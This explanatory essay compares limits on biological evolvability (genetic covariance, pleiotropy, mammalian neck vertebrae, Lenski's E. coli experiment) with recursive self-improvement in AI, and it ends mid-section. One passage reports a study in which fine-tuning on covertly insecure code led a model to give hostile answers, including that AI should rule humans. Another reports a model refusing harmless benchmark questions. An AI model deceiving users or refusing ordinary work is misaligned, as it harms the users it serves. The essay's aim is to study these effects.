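# What limits on evolvability in biology imply for recursive self-improvement in AI

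## What are evolvability and recursive self-improvement?

Evolvability is the capacity of a lineage to produce heritable variation that natural selection can use. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve the means of improving later AI systems. Both terms concern the ability to produce further improvement, which is separate from current performance. An organism may be well adapted to its environment but belong to a lineage that can hardly change. Similarly, a computer program may score well on every test but be no help in building a better program.

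Since the 1990s, biologists have identified many reasons why lineages stall, slow down or improve only in certain directions. Whether these reasons also apply to AI matters to a long dispute about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems would design better AI systems at an increasing pace.

### Evolution in outline

A bacterium reproduces by copying its DNA and splitting in two. DNA is a long molecule whose sequence of chemical units carries the instructions for building the cell, and a gene is a stretch of that sequence. The copying is very accurate but not perfect, and a lasting change in the sequence is called a mutation. A cell with a mutation passes it on to its descendants, which is called heredity.

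Most mutations have no noticeable effect or are harmful, but one might let a cell take up sugar faster. Its descendants would divide a little sooner than their neighbours, and after enough generations they would make up nearly the whole population. Biologists call this natural selection. Fitness means reproductive success, and it depends on the surroundings. The same mutation may be useless or harmful in a flask without sugar. A lineage is an ancestor and its descendants, here the mutant cell and all the cells descended from it.

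This account does not depend on DNA. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that natural selection is "substrate neutral" and applies to any entity that fits its logic. Successive versions of an AI system can therefore form a lineage, where fitness is the score or share of resources that decides which versions developers keep and build on. AI development can be described in these evolutionary terms, but that does not show that software faces the same obstacles as bacteria.

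### Evolvability: what a lineage could produce

Selection needs variation to act on, and lineages differ in how readily they supply useful variation. Biologists call this evolvability but have not settled on a single definition, and *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* compares three. Kirschner and Gerhart mean an organism's capacity to generate heritable variation in its phenotype (its observable traits), whether or not the variation is useful. Houle means the variation currently present in a population, which governs its immediate response to selection. Wagner and Altenberg mean the genome's ability to produce adaptive variants, including variants that no living member of the population yet has. The Wagner and Altenberg definition matters most for self-improvement, because the question there is what a system could become.

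On that reading, evolvability is a disposition, meaning a capacity that a thing has even when it is not exercising it. *Evolvability as a Disposition* (Brigandt, Villegas and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea using the example of proteins, which have the capacity to fold. Dispositions can be hard to observe. For example, horseshoe crabs have changed little in shape since the Jurassic, which may be because they lack the capacity to vary or because selection has kept them as they are. *Evolvability* (Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, lists the case as unresolved.

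What evolvability consists of depends on the time span. Over a few generations it comes down mostly to additive genetic variance, written Vₐ. The individuals in a population carry different versions of many genes. Some of these versions have effects that simply add up, whatever other genes are present, and parents pass such effects on directly. Vₐ is the part of the variation in a trait that comes from them. To compare one trait with another, biologists divide it by the square of the trait's average, μ:

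Iₐ = Vₐ / μ²

Iₐ, expressed as a percentage, is the change in the trait per generation when selection on the trait is as strong as selection on fitness itself. At that rate, the trait doubles in ln 2 / Iₐ generations. The median across the 2,656 estimates that Pélabon and colleagues tabulate is 0.37 per cent, so the trait would double in 187 generations. For linear measures of size, such as length, the median is 0.10 per cent, and doubling would take about 700 generations.

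How evolvable a trait looks depends heavily on the measure. Heritability, the more familiar one, divides Vₐ by the total variation in the trait. By that measure, lengths look highly evolvable (a median of 0.40) and fitness hardly at all (0.02). On the mean-scaled measure the order reverses, with 0.10 per cent for lengths and 1.28 per cent for fitness. This is largely because fitness also varies a lot for other reasons, including luck, which increases the total that heritability divides by. Neither measure accounts for genetic correlations, which cause selection on one trait to change others.

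Explaining evolution over millions of years also requires explaining Vₐ itself. Mutations change DNA, but selection acts on bodies, which DNA shapes through development, the process by which a fertilised egg becomes an organism. Biologists call the correspondence between DNA and body the genotype–phenotype map. When the map changes, so does the range of forms that later mutations can produce. For example, cichlids, a family of freshwater fish, have far more varied feeding structures than the related sunfish family. A change in development that let the upper and lower jaws in the throat move independently may explain why. Such a change can be important because of the forms it lets descendants evolve, even if it does little for the first fish that has it.

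Development also affects how much variation an organism can survive. The biologist interviewed in *Beyond Darwin* points out that random changes to a machine either have no effect or break it, whereas organisms often keep working despite such changes and so accumulate variation.

The short and long time scales are connected, though biologists do not fully know how. In 1953 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson found no link between how variable populations are and how fast they evolve. Later studies found one over spans of up to hundreds of thousands of years.

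### Recursive self-improvement: from Good's argument to present usage

The statistician I. J. Good published the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) takes it as a starting point. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

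A machine's ability to design a better machine does not by itself imply an intelligence explosion, because the improvement might be small or take a lot of effort. If each generation gained half as much as the one before, improvement would never stop, but the total would never exceed twice the first gain. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky, who defends the possibility of an explosion, frames the question in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning whether the gains from one round of improvement are large enough to sustain the next. Researchers have since written growth equations for this.

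Current definitions of recursive self-improvement differ mainly in how much they require. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require only that AI help with its own research and development, so that the improved systems help more. They consider weak loops that include people, such as AI-assisted chip design, to be arguably under way. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces a narrower usage to Yudkowsky's writings on "seed AI" from 2001 onwards, in which an improvement must expand the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) is stricter still. It requires that the mechanism that revises how the system learns also be revised, and that later rounds use the revised version.

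Much of what is called self-improvement falls short of recursive self-improvement. Self-Refine, a method surveyed in *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), has a language model draft an answer, criticise the draft and rewrite it. This improves the answer, but nothing carries over to the next task. In STaR, a model generates chains of reasoning, filters them and trains on those that remain. The model keeps this improvement and reasons better on the next task, but the training recipe stays the same. One improvement changes how the next comes about only when the system changes the recipe and the new recipe is used to produce the next version.

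Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, put the distinction into two equations. Let xₜ be the learner at round t, for example a robot's way of grasping objects. Let φₜ be the improver, meaning the procedures that select experience, construct feedback and accept changes, and let Dₜ be the experience available in that round. With U for updating and R for revision:

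xₜ₊₁ = U(φₜ; xₜ, Dₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

A robot that trains on its failed grasps changes x. If it also detects that its data include too few cases of objects slipping, revises how it gathers practice data, and uses the revised procedure from then on, it changes φ as well. If the learning process is fixed, φ stays the same and the second equation has no effect.

A changed improver is not necessarily a better one. To test whether it is, Han and colleagues propose giving the old and new improvers identical learners and the same resources, then comparing the later gains on independent tests. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) has a similar standard. The successor must achieve a comparable further improvement with strictly less work than its producer, or a greater one with the same resources, and the producer must have contributed causally to making it. A series of increasingly better agents does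 not meet this standard, as Liu and colleagues warn, because a fixed update strategy can also produce one.

Bacteria show the same differences. A bacterium that switches on its enzymes for a new sugar has adjusted within its lifetime without changing its DNA. A mutation that speeds up sugar uptake stays in the lineage. A mutation that damages DNA repair makes later mutations more frequent, which changes how the lineage varies from then on. Evolvability in this sense is the biological counterpart of φ, except that only mutation and selection revise it, whereas a developer or an AI system may revise φ on purpose.

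### Matching the terms

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe AI development in evolutionary terms: candidate updates supply the variation, evaluation determines which of them are accepted, and whatever persists carries their effects into later versions. These terms correspond roughly to bacterial evolution as follows.

| | Bacteria | AI development |
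|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Copying errors in DNA; genes from other bacteria | Changes to code, data, training methods or model weights, from people or AI systems |
| Inheritance | DNA passes to both daughter cells | Later versions reuse weights, code, stored memories and training data |
| Selector | None; survival and division in the surroundings | An evaluator: a test, a model or a person |
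| Fitness | Number of surviving descendants | Score, or share of computing power, money and users |
| Generation time | About twenty minutes to many hours | Minutes for an edit to an agent's code; weeks or months for a new large model |

The inheritance row fits least well. Bacteria do not normally write what they learn into their DNA, whereas an AI system can store a lesson for a successor to train on. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, names this inheritance of acquired traits as one way evolving AI would differ from organisms. Human culture is a closer parallel. Genewein and colleagues accordingly split recursive improvement into a genetic kind (changes to code and hardware designs), a cultural kind (reusable data, tools and proofs) and a cooperative kind (division of labour among many systems). They add that AI systems, unlike people, have rapid and fine-grained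 access to their own "genes", so the genetic kind could matter far more for AI than it has for *Homo sapiens*.

Who or what does the selecting may also change. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment, as it does for wild bacteria. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) begin with the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify delaying cheap protective measures. That argument concerns policy and does not address how close the threat is.

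### A test for whether a limit carries over

Two processes can match on every row of such a table and still face different obstacles. Yudkowsky argues for looking at underlying causes instead of historical parallels. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942. Each time the operators drew the control rod out by six inches, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the count would keep climbing. He could predict this because he understood how neutrons behave in uranium, whereas someone who saw only the earlier readings would have expected another plateau. The count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

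To test whether a biological limit applies to AI, we can identify its cause in organisms and then ask whether AI development contains that cause. If it does, the limit should appear there too, however different the two systems look. If it does not, the biology gives no reason to expect the limit, though AI may have a similar-looking one with a different cause. For example, when researchers bred zebrafish for heat tolerance, selection lowered the tolerance much more easily than it raised it, possibly because of biochemical limits at high temperatures. AI test scores might level off in a similar way for reasons unrelated to biochemistry. The test also depends on knowing the biological cause, and biologists have not yet agreed on one for horseshoe crabs.

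Some limits on evolvability come from the material and history of organisms. Almost all mammals, including mice and giraffes, have seven neck vertebrae. The number varies widely in birds, which allows flamingos to have long, flexible necks. The biologist Frietson Galis has suggested that mutations affecting the number in mammals also do harm elsewhere in the body, because of how the embryo's neck develops. AI systems have no embryos, so this limit doesn't apply to them, but a single change may well have several effects in software too.

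Blind local search is a different sort of cause. It tries small changes at random and keeps only those that help immediately. Suppose two mutations together would give a better enzyme, but either one alone makes it worse. The worse designs in between form a fitness valley, and selection tends to remove cells with one mutation before they acquire the other. A programmer changing a file format faces a similar problem, since altering only the code that writes files, or only the code that reads them, breaks the program. But the programmer can change both before running the test. An AI system that plans ahead can do the same, but the biological limit still applies to one that makes single edits and discards any that lower its score.

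Other causes are present in any improvement process. A farmer whose scale reads to the nearest half kilogram will seldom pick out a hen that is ten grams heavier than her neighbour. Foresight does not help, because the information is missing, so a brilliant designer with too coarse a test has the same problem. Genewein and colleagues call the AI version the "evaluation problem": without feedback that scales rapidly and still works on systems beyond human ability, self-improvement may stall or degenerate. AI can help build finer tests, which may loosen the limit, but somebody then has to check whether the new tests are any good.

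## What stops improvement in every direction at once?

Plant breeders want soybeans with more protein and more oil, but they have trouble getting both. Plants with seeds high in one tend to be low in the other, and their offspring inherit this tendency, so a breeder who keeps the plants with the most protein also keeps plants with less oil. Each trait may have high additive genetic variance (Vₐ) even though hardly any plants are high in both.

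### Lande's equation and the G matrix

In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande extended the single-trait theory to many traits at once. Tsuboi, Sztepanacz and colleagues (2024), in *The Paradox of Predictability Provides a Bridge Between Micro- and Macroevolution*, give his equation as:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ lists the change in each trait's average over one generation, and β lists how strongly selection favours an increase in each trait. G is a table called the G matrix. Its diagonal holds the additive genetic variance of each trait, and the other entries hold the covariances, which are positive when inherited increases in two traits tend to come together and negative when an increase in one tends to come with a decrease in the other. Written out for two traits, the equation becomes:

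Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz̄₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

The response of each trait thus has a part due to selection on that trait and a part due to selection on the other.

Suppose that protein and oil each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.9 (numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not measured in soybeans). If the breeder selects equally for more of both, with β₁ = β₂ = 1, each trait increases by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, a tenth of what it would with no covariance. If the breeder selects for more protein and less oil, with β₁ = 1 and β₂ = −1, protein rises by 1.9 and oil falls by 1.9, which is nineteen times as much change in each trait. The biologist Dolph Schluter called the directions with the most variation "genetic lines of least resistance".

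A breeder may also want more protein without losing any oil. Hansen and Houle (2008), in *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters*, developed a measure for this situation. The conditional evolvability of a trait is the evolvability that remains when the traits correlated with it must stay where they are. In the example, selecting for protein alone would lower oil by 0.9 per generation. To prevent that, the breeder has to select for oil as well, with a strength of 0.9, because −0.9 × 1 + 1 × 0.9 = 0. The response in protein is then 1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. For any two traits the formula is:

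c₁ = G₁₁ − G₁₂² / G₂₂

Holding oil steady reduces the breeder's progress in protein by 81 per cent. Real correlations can be much weaker. *Evolvability and constraint in the evolution of three‐dimensional flower morphology* reports that in the plant *Dalechampia scandens*, the distance between the male and female parts of the flower keeps 84.8 per cent of its evolvability when two traits that affect the flower's fit to its pollinator are held fixed.

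These figures depend on which traits the researcher has measured. In *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection*, Holstad, Voje and colleagues held overall body size constant in 25 G matrices from animal species, which lowered the median evolvability of the other traits by 43 per cent. Holding more traits constant would lower it further, but nobody knows by how much. Pélabon and colleagues warn that most published conditional evolvabilities are probably too high for this reason.

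### Missing variation, pleiotropy and fixed budgets

A G matrix records that two traits vary together but not why, and the reason decides whether a lineage can eventually escape.

Sometimes the necessary variation is missing. If the covariance in the soybean example had been −1 instead of −0.9, selection for both traits would have produced no response, although each trait would still have varied as much as before. Development can also hide variation. Nearly all plants in the phlox family have five petals because their development produces five despite differences in DNA, so selection for a sixth petal would have very little variation to act on. In such cases more selection does not help, and the lineage needs a new source of variation.

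Pleiotropy can limit improvement even when variation exists. A gene is pleiotropic when it affects several traits, so a mutation that improves one trait may damage another. Other genes may affect the first trait without damaging the second, or a later mutation may repair the damage, so the correlation between the traits can weaken over time. Pleiotropy also has an advantage. Pélabon and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Hansen, point out that when each gene affects many traits, more genes affect each trait, so mutation supplies it with more variation.

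Traits that draw on the same fixed supply cannot all increase at once. A gram of a seed's mass that is oil cannot also be protein, whatever the seed's genes. Mutations can change how the seed divides its mass, but only a larger seed can hold more grams of both. Mechanics imposes similar limits. A jaw cannot be best at both biting hard and closing fast, because lever arrangements that increase force reduce speed.

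Pleiotropic side effects can also go unnoticed for a long time. In *Genotype-fitness mapping of adaptive mutants reveals shifting low-dimensional structure across divergent environments*, Ghosh, Kinsler and colleagues (2026) measured the fitness of about 4,000 yeast mutants that had adapted to growth on limited sugar. They tested the mutants under three main regimes, one with added salt, and made about twenty small changes to each regime, such as raising the temperature by two degrees. A few underlying dimensions were enough to predict fitness under each regime, but those dimensions differed between regimes. Many mutants that did well in their original conditions did worse than their ancestor in salt. Ghosh and colleagues explain this by "limiting functions". Only a few of a cell's many functions limit its growth at any one time, and damage to the others does not show until conditions change.

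### Seven neck vertebrae

Nearly all mammal species have seven neck vertebrae. *Breaking constraint of mammalian axial formulae* reports that the number has rarely changed in over 200 million years of mammalian evolution. Missing variation doesn't explain this, because mammals do produce young with six or eight. Varela-Lasheras, Bakker and colleagues (2011), in *Breaking evolutionary and pleiotropic constraints in mammals*, estimate that about 7.5 per cent of human conceptions have a number other than seven, and report that virtually none of these individuals live long enough to reproduce.

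The usual change is a rib on the seventh neck vertebra, which makes it resemble the first vertebra of the chest. *High incidence of cervical ribs indicates vulnerable condition* describes the rib itself as relatively harmless, though about 90 per cent of people who have one die before reproductive age. The danger comes from the problems that accompany the rib, including major birth defects and childhood cancer at about 120 times the normal rate. Varela-Lasheras and colleagues attribute this to timing. The embryo sets the number of neck vertebrae early, while it is also laying down its main body axes, and these processes interact so strongly that disturbing one tends to disturb the others.

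This is good evidence that the neck rarely changes alone, but weaker evidence that pleiotropic mutations are the reason. An environmental disturbance of the early embryo can also produce the extra rib without a pleiotropic mutation. *Homeotic transformations reflect departure from the mammalian 'rule of seven' cervical vertebrae* also describes a rival explanation, in which the fixed number of neck vertebrae is a by-product of the evolution of the muscular diaphragm.

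Sloths and manatees are the exceptions to the rule of seven neck vertebrae. Varela-Lasheras and colleagues examined their skeletons and found other abnormalities in the animals with an unusual neck, but none in related species with seven vertebrae. The side effects have therefore not gone away. The proposed explanation is that they do these animals less harm, because a slow metabolism may keep cancer rare and an inactive animal suffers less from a rib that presses on nerves. Similarly, extra toes are rare among wild mammals but common in many dog breeds, whose owners keep alive animals that would otherwise have died. A pleiotropic constraint thus depends on how much harm the side effect does in the animal's surroundings, as well as on the side effect itself.

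### The two jaws of cichlid fish

A lineage can also escape by becoming more modular, meaning that its parts can change without disturbing one another. Modularity brings the covariances between parts in the G matrix closer to zero. The best-known example is cichlid fish, which catch food with their mouth jaws and crush it with a second set in the throat. In 1973 the zoologist Karel Liem proposed that this division of labour freed each set to specialise, which would help explain how hundreds of species with different diets evolved in East Africa's lakes.

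Ronco and Salzburger (2021), in *Tracing evolutionary decoupling of oral and pharyngeal jaws in cichlid fishes*, tested the idea on 234 species from Lake Tanganyika. The two jaws had evolved together along the main axes of shape but largely independently along most of the others. Their rates of change became uncoupled only in about the last two million years of a radiation that began about ten million years ago. Conith and Albertson (2021), in *The cichlid oral and pharyngeal jaws are evolutionarily and genetically coupled*, found less support for the idea. Across 88 African species, the shapes of the two jaws were correlated (0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1). They then crossed two species and found about the same correlation in 409 descendants, as well as a region of DNA that affects both jaws.

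The studies differ in species and measurements, and they conflict less than their titles suggest. Both allow for partial independence, and neither supports the textbook picture of two jaws evolving freely. Jaws that work separately may not vary separately. *Developmental and Functional Interactions Structure Patterns of Variational Modularity*, a study of a wrasse (another fish with jaws in its throat), notes that the two sets of jaws have their own muscles and work separately in the living fish, but it found no evidence that they evolve separately. It suggests that an old network of genes, which forms the teeth of both, keeps them linked.

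### Does G predict long-term evolution?

Lande's equation covers one generation, but it predicts evolution over millions of years better than many biologists expected. They had expected little because selection changes direction over longer periods, and G itself may change. Of 36 studies of multiple traits that Tsuboi and colleagues cite, 30 found that populations or species had diverged more in the directions with more variation. In one of them, the pattern of variation within one species of fruit fly closely matched the rates at which wing shape had evolved across 110 species over at least 30 million years. Holstad and colleagues found that evolvability explained 30 per cent of the differences in how far traits had diverged among living populations, though only 12 per cent among species.

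Variation predicts the direction in which lineages evolve, but a simple shortage of it does not explain why they change so slowly. They had far more variation than the observed changes required. Holstad and colleagues calculate that a trait of moderate evolvability under moderate selection would need 29 generations to change by 5 per cent, the median change in their fossil data. The median time between their fossil samples was 35,115 years. For fly wings, Tsuboi and colleagues cite a calculation that random drift alone should have produced change 10,000 times as fast as the observed rate.

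Holstad and colleagues suggest that the best value of a trait fluctuates within limits and that populations follow it, with less variable traits lagging behind and so moving less. *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* (Cai, 2026) offers an explanation based on pleiotropy, in which one mutation affects several traits. Cai simulated populations of 500 flies for 20,000 generations, using measured effects of mutations on the wing and applying selection only to wing size. Wing shape still diverged in the directions with the most variation. Strong selection on size also slowed this divergence about a hundredfold, because most mutations that changed shape also changed size, and selection removed them. The simulation shows that selection on one trait could be enough to produce the pattern, but not that it did so in nature, and genetic variation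 in real flies is spread over more dimensions than the model produces.

Development may be why the pattern lasts. *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* found similar biases in wing development in two fly families that separated around 60 million years ago. If development is the reason, G should predict evolution well while development stays the same, but poorly after a change like the one that gave cichlids their jaws.

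### Side effects when training neural networks

An AI model has no genes, but its training follows an equation of the same form as Lande's. A neural network contains a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. For each task i, let gᵢ be the gradient, the list of how much the score on that task rises when each weight increases slightly. A small training step that gives the tasks importance β₁ and β₂ changes the weights by η(β₁g₁ + β₂g₂), where η is the size of the step. To a first approximation, the score on task 1 then changes by:

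Δs₁ = η[(g₁·g₁)β₁ + (g₁·g₂)β₂]

The products of the gradients replace the variances and covariances in G. If the weight changes that raise one score lower the other, g₁·g₂ is negative and the two tasks interfere. With the numbers from the soybean example, training only on a new task raises its score by 1 and lowers the old task's score by 0.9. Mixing in enough of the old task's training material to prevent that loss reduces the gain to 0.19. The approximation holds for small steps of the simplest training method. An agent that edits its own code has no gradient to calculate, but its developers can build the table by recording how each trial edit affects every test.

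Neural networks have long been known to suffer from this kind of interference. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other digits and then taught it to add two. It soon lost the ability to add one, an effect now known as catastrophic forgetting. Large language models also forget when developers train them further on a narrow task, but how much they forget depends on the training method. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared training on worked examples with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept more of their old abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had shifted the model's behaviour on the new task. This suggests that the forgetting comes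 from pleiotropy rather than a fixed budget. If the network had run out of capacity, learning the same new skill should have caused about as much forgetting with either method.

Side effects can also appear in behaviour that seems unrelated to the training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security flaws without telling them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including statements that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave practically none. The effect did not appear when users in the training examples explained that they needed the flawed code for a security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the effect must have come from what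 the examples implied about whoever was writing it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) identifies part of the mechanism. Certain patterns of activity inside the network, one of which corresponds to a villainous character, became stronger during the narrow training and caused the bad answers outside the training task. As with the embryo's neck, one early cause affects many later outcomes. But further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model, whereas mammals have had no comparable repair for their necks in 200 million years. Someone has to notice the damage before repairing it, and a developer who tests only the quality of the code will not. The yeast mutants that failed in salt had the same kind of hidden defect.

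Some losses look like trade-offs but occur because the evaluator leaves out one of the goals. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it claims 70 per cent confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers made calibration worse. Such training rewards a lucky guess as much as a justified answer, so in Lande's terms the β on calibration is zero. Adding a term that rewarded accurate statements of confidence improved calibration without reducing accuracy, which shows that the two goals were compatible.

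Safety measures can also reduce capability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that most people find easy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6 per cent of the time, although the questions were harmless, and this lowered its score from 67.4 to 63.0 per cent. The loss was modest, and Claude Fable 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, refused less than half as often.

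### Uneven gains and correlated scores

The same test shows that a single method of improvement can help much more with some tasks than with others. Kelly and colleagues grouped their 544 questions into families of four close variants, and counted a family as solved only if the model answered every variant correctly in four attempts out of four. They varied how much reasoning the models did before answering. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score on mathematical and rule-following tasks rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent. Its score on visual tasks, such as counting objects in a picture, rose from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent. Across all the models, visual mistakes made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

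Reasoning longer is more like an organism's adjustment within its lifetime than like a mutation, because it leaves the model itself unchanged. It is still a clear example of missing variation, since varying the amount of reasoning changes some abilities a lot but visual perception very little. Selecting for better perception would therefore achieve little. If a model has misread a picture, reasoning further from the misreading will seldom correct it. An AI system that improved mainly by reasoning more would get better at mathematics and programming while its visual perception stayed about the same.

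This weakness in vision need not last. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved 90.2 per cent of the visual families and the weakest model solved 4.1 per cent, so other changes to models clearly improve vision. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that earlier models had failed, which overstates the weakness in everyday use. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), a second benchmark with 2,876 image questions that people answer reliably, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

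Trade-offs are hard to find when we compare whole models instead of single changes. In the results of Kelly and colleagues, models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in vision, with a correlation of about 0.87 across the 18 models. GPT-6.2 Astra was first or joint first in all four task categories. In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found the same on standard benchmarks, with one general factor accounting for about 80 per cent of the differences among roughly a hundred models.

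The positive correlation between abilities across AI models is encouraging for broad improvement, and it counts against any simple claim that AI must lose one ability to gain another. But the abilities may still compete. In 1986, the biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong asked why animals that put a lot of resources into reproduction often also survive well. They compared this to household spending. A family that spends more on its house has less left for a car, but across a whole town the people with big houses also have big cars, because some people are richer. AI models likewise differ enormously in computing power and data, and these differences can produce a positive correlation between abilities that compete within any one budget. Developers can therefore use correlations between finished models to predict what more resources will do, but to learn what a single modification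 will do, they have to make it and test the model's other abilities.

### Separate modules and separate models

Engineers can reduce interference much more directly than evolution did in cichlids. They can freeze a model's weights and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter, for each new task. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. A lineage of fish cannot preserve its old jaw in this way while it evolves a new one. Engineers can also keep several specialised models and send each request to the one that suits it.

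Using separate models for different abilities has drawbacks. When abilities share weights, training on one task can interfere with another, but it can also improve it, as happens when g₁·g₂ is positive. Separate models lose this benefit. They also require a system to choose which model handles each request, and its mistakes affect every later step. Total computing power is still limited, so whatever is used for one specialist model is unavailable for the others.

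The cichlids and wrasses also suggest that parts can work separately and still share causes. Models from competing companies have separate weights, but their developers use similar methods and much of the same public data. Kelly and colleagues found that the models tended to fail on the same questions. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant but had little trouble with the other three. Sending that question to a different company's model would usually have produced another wrong answer.

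## Why do evolving populations improve ever more slowly?

Even a population with plenty of useful variation tends to improve more slowly as it adapts. The longest direct record of this slowdown comes from twelve flasks of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The microbiologist Richard Lenski set them up in 1988 to answer several questions, including how long fitness can keep increasing (*What is adaptation by natural selection?*, 2017).

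### The long-term evolution experiment

Each flask holds ten millilitres of liquid with a little glucose, which the bacteria use up within a day. Each day a researcher moves 1 per cent of each population into a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold again. That takes about 6.6 doublings, so the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations a day, or 2,400 a year. They cannot exchange genes, so all new variation comes from mutation.

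Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample of each population at −80 °C. The frozen cells stay alive, so bacteria can later compete against their ancestors. Mauger (2025) reports in *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* that the experiment moved to Texas in 2022 and has since returned to Michigan State University. Jeffrey Barrick, who now runs it, writes in *Return of the coli* (2025) that his team restarted the populations at generation 82,000 in September 2025. By the end of November, they had frozen samples from generation 82,500.

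Researchers measure fitness by mixing an evolved population with a reference strain, such as the ancestor, and letting the two compete for the same glucose. They count both at the start and end. Six of the populations descend from a strain that forms red colonies on a special plate and six from a nearly identical strain that forms white ones, so researchers can tell competitors apart by pairing different colours. Fitness (w) is the growth rate of the evolved population divided by that of its competitor. Suppose that in one day the evolved bacteria multiply 150-fold and the ancestor 50-fold. Growth rates are proportional to the logarithms of these numbers, so w = ln 150 / ln 50 = 1.28.

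After 50,000 generations, a typical population had a fitness of about 1.7. One change was that the evolved bacteria began growing almost at once after each transfer, whereas the ancestor took about an hour.

### Two curves, with and without a ceiling

In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two simple curves to the first 50,000 generations. With t for the number of generations, they are:

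Hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

Power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

In the hyperbola, fitness approaches 1.7007 but never reaches it, because the fraction t / (t + 4431) is always less than 1. The power law has no ceiling, although the rate of improvement keeps falling. Once t is large, multiplying it by ten multiplies fitness by 10^0.0950, or about 1.24. Each further gain of 24 per cent therefore takes nine times as many generations as have already passed.

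| Generations | Fitness under the hyperbola | Fitness under the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 500,000 | 1.69 | 2.11 |
| 5,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.62 |

The curves differ little over the generations observed so far, but a great deal later on. At its present pace, the experiment will reach generation 500,000 in about 170 years. A quicker test than waiting is to fit both curves to the early data and see which predicts the rest. When Wiser and his co-authors fit them to only the first 20,000 generations, the hyperbola predicted too little further improvement, while the power law was accurate.

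In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) then tested the curves on new data. The hyperbola predicted a fitness gain of 1.3 per cent between generations 40,000 and 60,000, and the power law predicted 3.9 per cent. To detect such small differences, they ran more than 1,100 competitions, using a strain from generation 40,000 as the competitor instead of the much weaker ancestor. The nine populations they could test gained 5.1 per cent on average, far more than the hyperbola predicted and somewhat more than the power law predicted, though the second gap would be at least this large by chance about one time in thirty if the power law were exactly right.

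No finite experiment can show that fitness has no limit. These results count against a ceiling at 1.70, but a higher ceiling might fit them. Lenski and colleagues conclude only that adaptation can continue "indefinitely—or at least for a long time". They add that the power law's predictions are not absurd, because even for millions of generations ahead it predicts growth rates that some bacterial species already reach under ideal conditions.

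In a short experiment, a slow rise in fitness can look like a plateau. *Conserved rod-to-spherical shape transitions in Escherichia coli through primordial experimental adaptations* describes six lineages that adapted to a new food source. They improved quickly for about 500 generations and then changed little over the next 500. The paper interprets this as the approach to a plateau. But fitness in Lenski's experiment was still rising after 60,000 generations, so 1,000 are probably too few to tell a plateau from a slow rise.

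### Why beneficial mutations help less

Improvement could slow down because beneficial mutations run out, or because each one helps less. Epistasis occurs when a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. In diminishing-returns epistasis, a beneficial mutation tends to help less in a fitter organism. For example, a mutation might raise fitness by 10 per cent in the ancestor but by only 4 per cent in a well-adapted descendant.

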